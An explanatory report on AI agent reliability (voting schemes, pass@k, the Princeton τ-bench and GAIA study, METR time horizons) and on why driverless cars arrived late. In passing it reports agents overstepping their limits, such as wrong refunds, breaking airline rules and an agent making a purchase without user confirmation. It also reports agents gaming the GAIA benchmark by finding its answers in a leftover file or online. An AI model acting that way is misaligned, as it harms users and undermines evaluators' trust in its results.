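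They split the puzzle into single moves and gave each move to a fresh copy of a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so a long record of earlier turns could not cause errors. It returned the next move and the resulting position. Several copies worked on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

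If each copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

The table uses a *p* of 99.9%, roughly the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues measured.

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
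|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote adds three nines of reliability and takes about one more answer per move. Engineers who have to find and fix failures one at a time gain far less reliability for their effort. But voting, like retries, works only if the failures are mostly random.

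If the model were more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one at one position in every 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and extra votes would make the system more likely to get them wrong. Meyerson and colleagues tested for errors that repeat by asking the model about the same 10,000 positions twice, and it got none of them wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw out the model's answers when they were unusually long or in the wrong format, because its reasoning had often gone wrong in those cases. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

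Voting also needs small steps whose answers can be compared. Checking whether two copies of a model chose the same move is simple, but two agents asked to write a marketing plan will never produce identical text, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. If each agent made 5,000 moves before a vote, most attempts would contain a mistake even at 99.9% accuracy per move. By the researchers' formula, the cost per move would be nearly 150 times as high.

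The puzzle was also unusually suitable because the researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to test whether language models can follow a plan for a very long time. They have also tried letting agents decide how to split up a task, and call their first results, on multiplying large numbers, promising.

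Most office work requires someone to work out a plan first. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so retrying from an earlier point would have repeated it. Agents could also vote on the plan, but copies of the same model may all prefer the same bad one.

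## How reliable are AI agents now?

An AI agent that completes a task once may fail the next time it gets the same instructions. Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, show how much this matters.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

*pass@k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task. *pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then

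pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^k = *p*^*k*

The table uses an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Attempts | At least one success (pass@k) | Success every time (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 17% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works. Someone who films the best of several runs for a demonstration is also showing pass@k, which rises with every retry. An airline whose agent makes the same kind of booking change for eight customers needs all eight to succeed. Pass^8 measures the chance of that, which falls as the number of customers grows.

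Real agents, however, don't have the same chance of success on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, which would make pass@6 about 67% and pass^6 about 33%. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance on each task, the figures would have been 98% and less than 2%. Retrying therefore helps much less than the formula suggests, but a company could rely on the agent for about a third of these tasks if it knew in advance which ones.

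### τ-bench and the Princeton study

*τ-bench*, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents on customer service for an airline and an online shop. In each task, a language model plays a customer with an identity, a history and a goal, such as changing to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and must follow written rules on matters such as refunds and fees. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the agent passes only if they match.

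Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. One was the 26 airline tasks left after the faulty ones were removed. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and that people typically answer with over 90% accuracy. The researchers evaluated the models with twelve metrics in four groups.

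| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Resistance to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Compare accuracy with and without the change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100 |
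| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Have another language model, GPT-4o, read the record |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and the overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. GPT-4o reworded the instructions for each task in five versions that imitated real users, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers changed the data formats by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or turning 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM.

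Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy climbed steadily. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, the 15 agents' averages over both benchmarks range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google has scores for two generations of the same product line, released 13 months apart.

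| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Consistency improved by only 0.05 on GAIA and 0.03 on τ-bench, much less than predictability did. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of only 0.61 on GAIA. According to the dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

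Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents usually choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do the same task in more ways.

### Which parts of reliability improved?

Calibration improved noticeably, but some of the measured gain probably came from higher accuracy rather than from agents getting better at recognizing their own mistakes. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every task is overconfident by 35 points if its accuracy is 60%, but by only 15 points if its accuracy is 80%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, and the calibration score rose by a similar amount, from 0.73 to 0.89.

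Deferral also depends on discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. Guessing scores 0.5. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77, while its successor scored only 0.57 despite being much more accurate. On τ-bench, the score rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. But when agents skipped the τ-bench tasks they were least confident about, most did no better on the rest than if they had skipped tasks at random.

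Newer models broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. At a 6% rate, an airline with 10,000 requests a day would have about 600 in which the agent broke a rule, although most violations in the study did little or moderate harm. The τ-bench rules covered matters such as refunds and identity checks, and the agents had only a small set of airline tools. An agent with more tools has more ways to exceed its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue, with the benefit of hindsight, that testing for broken rules could have exposed the weakness before release.

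Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but some lost much of their accuracy when a user phrased the request differently. The fault test may have been too gentle. The testing software made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to the published code it retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about a tenth of the faults, or about one call in 48 overall, would have reached the agent.

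### Consistent failure

An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, because the score for each task is (2*p* − 1)^2, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent with low accuracy can also score high on robustness, which compares its accuracy after a change with its accuracy before. Claude 3 Haiku solved a fifth of its τ-bench tasks but scored 0.98 for robustness and 0.70 overall.

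The dashboard's scores can be used to separate tasks an agent always passed from tasks it always failed. Three of its pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give outcome consistency to three decimal places. The published method calls for five runs per task, but these scores fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), and no number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) gives that figure. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and one-ninth if they don't, so GPT-5.5's average of 0.829 means five tasks had mixed results.

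| Model | Released | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.76 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.80 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.83 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

(Ranges appear because the scores don't reveal whether a mixed task succeeded once or twice.)

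The number of unpredictable tasks fell only from seven to five, which fits the researchers' conclusion, while the number solved every time rose from at most three to 18 or 19. An airline deciding what to automate would care more about the tasks solved every time. It would also care about the unpredictable ones, because it can assign a person to a task the agent always fails, but a task the agent fails one time in three seems reliable until it fails.

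Three successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will succeed in all three runs 73% of the time, so GPT-5.5 may fail one time in ten on several of the tasks it solved in every run.

Models newer than those in the study may not do much better on this kind of work. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which covers a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.1 has the highest accuracy, 80.0%, although the list includes models as new as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each score comes from a single representative run, so luck could also explain why no newer model has beaten GPT-5.1, as could faulty tasks.

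### Is a reliability score redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues say reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but say current models are far from perfect accuracy.

Their own dashboard partly supports both sides. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have picked from the same group. Lower down, two agents had similar accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%, but scored 0.55 and 0.73 for outcome consistency. A buyer could not have told from accuracy alone that the first was much less consistent.

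The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. Its two benchmarks cover very little of what companies want agents to do. The researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), and a different one could change the results. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which are sometimes wrong. Where they could, the researchers also set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

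The final version of the paper corrects two problems in the preprint. An error in the outcome-consistency formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so the preprint's scores on that measure are too low. Some agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers, either in a file that the testing software left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The final version blocks these routes, and its general conclusion is the same.

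### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR's time horizons also give an indication of reliability, because METR reports them at two success rates. The newest model on its chart in May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about one to five. A little over a year earlier, it was one to four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on an older set of tasks. Since then, the 80% horizon has grown about twelvefold and the 50% horizon at least sixteenfold. The relative gap between them hasn't shrunk and may have grown slightly, but the 16 hours is only a lower bound, and the older ratio was noisy. If the logistic curve from the hazard-rate comparison holds, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean a 99% horizon of less than five minutes.

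METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model as strong as Mythos Preview passes most of them, so the point where METR's fitted curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one lucky success could move the estimate by hours. METR has also timed people on few of these long tasks.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, had made a similar complaint about shorter horizons. The best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six that lasted two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggested that Anthropic had avoided these in training for safety reasons. METR's own estimate of Claude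 Opus 4.5's horizon ranged from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The post also argued, less convincingly, that METR's choice of curve almost guaranteed a steady exponential trend. A METR employee replied with a different curve that gave the same trend, and another commenter got a similar one without assuming any particular curve. But the post had also recovered the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, without using which tasks it had passed. A horizon, even at 80%, therefore contains no information about consistency. An agent that always solves a particular four-fifths of the three-hour tasks would have the same 80% horizon as one with an 80% chance on each.

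METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a trend similar to the other two, but this is a guess based on two reliability levels far below what most unsupervised work needs. METR also says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work because they are well specified and a program can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

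### Is the gap closing?

At the reliability levels researchers can measure, agents have become much more reliable, but their capability has grown at least as fast. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons has not closed, and agents give mixed results on nearly as many τ-bench tasks as two years ago. I would not read either finding as proof that reliability is falling further behind capability, because the first rests on a lower bound and the second on a difference of two tasks.

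When errors are expensive, the break-even rule puts the reliability threshold at 99% or higher. Neither the 26 airline tasks nor METR's suite is large enough to show whether an agent has reached it. A company that wants to know has to count failures on its own cases and have people check the results.

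## Why did driverless cars arrive later than forecast?

Companies began promising dates for driverless cars in 2012, and nearly all of those dates have passed. Cars are therefore a good test of the reliability explanation, but sensor prices, laws, funding and maps could also have delayed them.

### What the forecasters said

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public record of promises about driverless cars since 2018. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

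The table has eight forecasts in their makers' words. Some are about capability, meaning what a car can do, and others are about a service that the public can use. ("Level 4" describes a car that needs no human driver within its operating domain.)

| Date | Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | "count on one hand the number of years" until people could experience it | 2017 | Service | Three years late, in Phoenix |
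| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | On his son's driving test: "My team are committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Late 2019 | Capability, nearly everywhere | Missed |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | 2021 | Service | Missed; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Service, at scale | Missed |
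| Nov 2017 | Dan Ammann, General Motors (GM) | "ready to deploy this technology, in large scale, in the most complex environments" | 2019 | Capability | Missed |
| Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | "First driverless 'taxi' service in a major US city", with fixed stops | No earlier than 2021 | Service | Roughly right; Phoenix opened in October 2020 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | "up to 20,000 I-PACEs to Waymo's fleet in the next few years" | 2022, according to Jaguar | Service, at scale | Missed; about 1,500 in May 2025 |
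| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | 2020 | Service, at scale | Missed; a small service began in 2025 |

Reporters published two versions of the forecast Brin made when California's governor signed the state's first driverless-car law. The table uses the one in Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). In *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, Chea (2012) wrote that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade. That version came true two years early, if rides in a Phoenix suburb count as commercial availability.

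Urmson, who ran Google's project, set the much harder goal of his son not needing a licence, which would require driverless cars to go nearly everywhere his son did. MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020* quotes him from March 2015. That October, Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. Their forecast was more accurate than most of those in the table.

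Ford's promise in a press release (Ford, 2016) was more limited than it looks. Ford's technology chief, Raj Nair, told investors that the cars would choose their own routes, but only in city areas for which Ford had detailed 3D maps (Thomson Reuters, *Ford Motor Co Smart Mobility Conference Call*, 2016). Waymo runs much the same kind of service today, so the idea that critics later raised the standard does not explain why Ford missed its date.

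Zimmer's forecast, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*, included earlier milestones. According to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016), he expected cars on fixed routes as early as 2017 and cars traveling under 25 miles an hour on changeable routes as early as 2018. Anyone who checked these milestones would have known by 2018 that the forecast was unlikely to come true.

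GM made claims about both readiness and commercial launch on the same day. Ammann's claim about readiness, reported in The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*, applied only if GM kept up its "current rate of change". GM's presentation promised a "commercial launch at scale", according to Engadget's *GM plans to put self-driving cars to work in cities in 2019* (2017). Ammann also told investors that safety would be "the deciding factor" in when GM removed the driver (Vanian, 2017). GM had thus named reliability as its main constraint two years before it missed its 2019 launch date.

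Musk's claims about what Teslas would be able to do are easy to confuse with his claims about Teslas giving rides. *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) reports his claim that more than a million Teslas would have the self-driving technology by the middle of 2020. The claim in the table, from Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, was about cars giving rides. Tesla was selling hundreds of thousands of cars a year, but a car with the right hardware can work as a robotaxi only when its software can drive unsupervised.

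Ford, GM and Tesla gave these dates to investors, so they had a reason to choose early ones. Brooks grades strictly. He does not count a service as fully driverless if remote staff sometimes tell the car what to do, and a commenter in calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused him of "rules lawyering". But Ford, GM, Lyft and Tesla would also fail under lenient grading, because none of them had a public driverless service by its deadline.

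### What tests and crashes showed about rare cases

A good demonstration supported the optimism of 2012. In November 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars over about 95 kilometres of streets on a closed air base in California. Six of the 11 finalists completed it. They dealt with junctions, parking and other moving cars, but the organisers had left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and so many of the rare cases found on public roads. Even so, the cars from MIT and Cornell ran into each other at low speed. Urmson, who helped lead the winning team, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Chris Urmson*) that a new laser sensor with many beams, which gave cars a detailed 3D picture of their surroundings, was a "game changing technology". It made obstacles much easier to detect, but the car still had to predict what they would do next.

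Google then moved to public roads, where it kept a person at the wheel. By September 2012 a dozen cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident, according to Google. Brin also gave a less flattering figure, about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by the driver, and said that was "not good enough". American drivers went roughly 526,000 miles between reported crashes at the time. (The comparison is loose, because an intervention may not have prevented a crash.)

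The software also required the driver to take over in construction zones, which Google could rely on only while there was a person in the car. Construction zones are still difficult. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) says Waymo's cars reportedly drove into construction areas on California freeways.

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 failed to handle a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. People cross this way every day, so the crash suggests that Uber was still working on common situations, rather than rare ones, when it was already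 testing on public roads at night.

In late 2017, Waymo was promising a commercial driverless service in the Phoenix area within a few months, according to SupplyChainBrain. It opened a paid service there in December 2018 with trained drivers at the wheel, and began driverless rides for the public in October 2020, nearly three years after the promise. It took this long even though Phoenix's suburbs have wide roads and little rain, which let Waymo avoid many rare cases.

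Cruise, GM's self-driving company, chose San Francisco, which has far more difficult streets. It was selling driverless rides there by March 2023, according to Semafor's *Getting the most out of life (while a robot drives you around)* (2023). On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

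Pulling over after a collision is nearly always sensible, but in this crash it made the injuries worse because the software had not recognised that a person was under the car. Koopman proposes a safe fallback for situations that the software cannot interpret, and the crash showed that the fallback can also fail in rare cases.

California suspended Cruise's permits the same month as the crash, and GM stopped Cruise's driverless service. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) says that, besides the crash, authorities were concerned about robotaxis causing traffic jams and getting in the way of emergency crews. Brooks adds that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

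### Why disengagement counts misled observers

A *disengagement* occurs when the person behind the wheel has to take over from the software during testing. California required companies to report their test miles and disengagements each year, and journalists used the reports to rank the companies. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, argued in 2020 that the counts did not show whether a car was ready. The White Viking's *Tech news 18* (2020), a repost of a news report, quotes him calling their usefulness "a myth", although GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New* (2020) reports that he praised the data as a picture of what was happening on the road. Vogt had an interest in the matter because the rankings compared Cruise with Waymo, but his argument had some merit.

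The simplest problem is that the takeover rate depends on where the car is tested. Suppose a car needs a human to take over once every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 1,000 miles in the city centre. If its owner splits the test miles equally between the two, the average is about one takeover every 1,900 miles. If 95% of the test miles are in the suburbs, the average rises to about one every 10,300 miles. The car appears more than five times as reliable, although its software has not improved.

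The counts also depend on the test drivers. A cautious driver takes over early and often, so a company can improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which makes the tests more dangerous. Nor do the counts show what would have happened without each takeover. A takeover counts the same whether the car might have hit a cyclist or merely waited too long at a junction.

Disengagement counts even ranked companies in the wrong order. In 2024, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in three cities, while Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had not yet opened a service to the public. Yet the commenter in calvinfo's thread gave California figures for that year of about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox. Waymo's count probably came mostly from cars testing something new, because its best-proven cars no longer had a test driver who could take over.

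GM based its 2019 date for driverless cars on "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months, SupplyChainBrain reported. But engineers fix the most common failures first, so such an early trend is likely to flatten just as the car approaches the reliability it needs.

### Sensor cost, law, money and maps

Tesla is the closest thing to a test of the rival explanations. It used inexpensive cameras, did without detailed maps, earned money from selling cars and could have launched in Texas, so sensor costs, mapping, funding and regulation did not stand in its way in 2020. Its robotaxis still arrived more than four years late, and they began service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat. The test is imperfect because, if Waymo is right that a car needs several kinds of sensor, Tesla's cheap sensors may be why its software took so long to become reliable.

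Sensor prices gave robotaxi companies less reason to wait than it may appear. Suppose the equipment adds $100,000 to a car that works for five years. At about 18 paid rides a day, the rate implied by Waymo's figures for September 2026, the equipment costs roughly $3 a ride. A driver paid $20 an hour who completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride. Nair told Ford's investors that the driver was the biggest cost in ride-hailing. GM's executives said in 2017 that lidar, the laser sensor, had become much cheaper to make, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM's Cruise Automation Reveals Progress*. Sensor cost better explains the absence of private driverless cars, because a family that drives an hour a day cannot spread $100,000 over thousands of fares.

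Several states permitted autonomous vehicles early. International Business Times reported in 2012 that California was the third state to pass a law on them, after Nevada and Florida. Texas allowed driverless cars from 2017, but public service did not open in Austin until 2025 and in San Antonio until 2026. Musk warned in 2019 that regulators would not approve robotaxis everywhere in time, but he did not need their approval in Texas.

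Texas alone is not enough to tell whether law caused the delay, because a company with one engineering team has to start somewhere, and Waymo started in Arizona. But Arizona was permissive too, and no state had a public driverless service before October 2020. Law has had more effect on where companies opened than when. Kara Kockelman, an engineering professor at the University of Texas, told KEDT that Waymo and Tesla had chosen Austin partly for the state's permissive rules. Law could also have delayed Ford's design, because US rules required a steering wheel and pedals, and Nair said the rules would have to change before production.

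Money was plentiful when the forecasts failed. According to The Robot Report, GM had paid more than $1 billion for Cruise in 2016, and Uber planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos. The Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg put Uber's order in doubt, and Bull describes a chill across the industry afterwards in *Self-driving cars still aren't the future* (Disconnect). Yet GearBrain noted that Waymo announced its 20,000 Jaguars nine days after the crash. Ford gave up in 2022 and GM in 2024, after their deadlines had passed. By then investors had seen how long the work was taking, so the loss of funding was partly a result of the reliability problem.

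Maps limit how quickly a service can spread, because a company that relies on them must survey each new area and keep the survey current. They do not explain why there was no service in places that companies had already mapped and were driving through every day with safety drivers. Maps also cannot prepare a car for every case. Nair said that Ford's cars would need to recognise a temporary traffic light that was not on the map.

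### Fleets that were already safe enough

Waymo's case does point towards cost as a cause of delay. Waymo had removed the drivers in Phoenix by October 2020, but took until early 2023 to complete its first million rider-only miles. It had agreed to take up to 20,000 Jaguars. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said it would build that many in the first two years of production, although its chief executive expected that putting them all into service would take "a number of years", according to *Jaguar and Waymo announce driverless car project using I-Pace electric SUV*. Brooks reports that Waymo had only about 1,500 in May 2025 and had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar, though it was equipping 2,000 more.

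Those early cars were probably safe enough already, since their miles are part of the 7.1 million in which Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If so, something other than the cars' driving kept the fleet small, most likely the cost of the cars and their support staff.

However, Waymo could not have known in 2021 how safe its cars were, because its fleet was too small to gather evidence quickly. A cautious company would have expanded slowly for that reason alone. Waymo has not published its costs per car for those years, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the slow expansion was due to caution and how much to cost.

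### How much of the delay each cause explains

The delays to the first driverless services can be roughly divided by cause, because the record shows what each company was still waiting for when its deadline passed.

| Company and place | Forecast | What arrived | Delay | Reliability and proof | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | Early 2018 | Public driverless rides, October 2020 | About 2.5 years | Nearly all | Little sign of any |
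| GM, San Francisco | End of 2019 | Permission to charge for driverless rides, June 2022 | 2.5 years | At least one year | Law, up to 18 months |
| Tesla, Austin | End of 2020 | Rides with an employee aboard, mid-2025 | 4.5 years | Nearly all | Cheap sensors, if they made the car less reliable |
| Ford | 2021 | Nothing | – | The main cause until 2022 | Money, after 2022 |

Law explains GM's delay better than it explains the others, but only in part. California had allowed tests with nobody in the car since April 2018, but GM's subsidiary Cruise did not run one in San Francisco until December 2020, so Cruise itself probably caused the first year of the delay. State regulators then took another 18 months, until June 2022, to let it charge for such rides. That wait was not purely legal either, because the regulators were partly waiting for evidence that the cars were safe.

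The time needed to achieve and prove reliability therefore explains most of the wait for the first driverless services, and between 40% and nearly all of it for the companies that eventually launched one. Reliability explains less of the failure to reach the promised numbers. Waymo's 20,000 Jaguars were supposed to provide a million trips a day, or 50 per car. At 18 trips per car, they would have provided only about 360,000, so the forecast would have failed even if every car had arrived on time and driven perfectly.

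## How far have robotaxis come, and what still stops them?

Waymo's paid rides have grown tenfold since 2024, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But it took all its robotaxis off freeways in November 2026, after several drove into construction zones.

### Growth since 2024

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
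| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | At least 13 |

Waymo reached ten markets by opening Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in a single month, Levin reports in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The openings were limited at first, and in Houston and Dallas Waymo took riders from a waiting list until August, when anyone could book. Nashville, Las Vegas and Denver followed. San Diego and Tampa, which Waymo was preparing in July, would bring the total to 15.

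Waymo's ride growth has slowed. Weekly rides increased fivefold in the 11 months to April 2025 and doubled in the next 11. In February 2026, co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana said the company would exceed one million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal (2026). In mid-November, Waymo still described its service as more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, as Popa reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). That figure is a minimum, but Waymo would probably have said if it were close to a million.

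Waymo has too few cars to meet the target of a million paid rides a week. Its latest recalls cover the whole fleet, which was 4,488 vehicles in November, up from 3,791 in April. At about 18 paid rides a day per car, that fleet can provide roughly 565,000 rides a week, and a million would take about 7,900 cars. Waymo reportedly planned to have about that many, 8,000, by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To reach 8,000, it would have to add about 3,500 cars in December, five times as many as it added in the previous seven months.

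Waymo raised $16 billion in February, so money is not an obvious obstacle, but the law is one in some places. Mawakana said Waymo can go from mapping a city to selling rides there in a few months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In New York City, Waymo's permit allowed testing only with a person in the car.

### Which other robotaxis have nobody in them?

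Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, KEDT reports. Registration does not show whether a car carries passengers or has an employee on board. In March, only a limited number of Tesla's cars in Austin ran without a person on board as a backup. On 9 November Tesla opened a service in San Antonio that KEDT describes as driverless. Tesla did not answer the station's questions, and it is unclear how many of its registered cars run without an employee on board.

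Zoox carries passengers in small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in a purpose-built pod with no driver's seat. The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, which reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. WeRide and Pony.ai also run driverless cars in parts of some Chinese cities.

| Operator | Where it carries the public | Size | Is there a person in the car to take over? |
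|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | At least 13 US markets | 4,488 cars | No, except in tests |
| Tesla | Texas and Florida | Over 1,500 cars registered in Texas | Not in some cars; the number is unclear |
| Zoox | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | Pilot services | No |
| Apollo Go | Chinese cities | About 250,000 rides a week in late 2025 | No, on those rides |

Tesla says on its website that its robotaxis have caused no injuries since they launched in Austin in 2025, though they have reportedly been in several collisions. The claim is hard to judge without a mileage figure. If human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo estimated for the places where it drove, Tesla would need about 1.1 million driverless miles without an injury to show, by the rule of three, that its cars do better.

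### Two studies of Waymo's safety

Only Waymo has published enough data for a proper comparison with human drivers. Its September 2026 analysis covers 270 million rider-only miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of June. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

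Waymo also claims that at least 841 people avoided injuries. This estimate is the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers minus the number Waymo's cars had, counting one person per crash. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 185.

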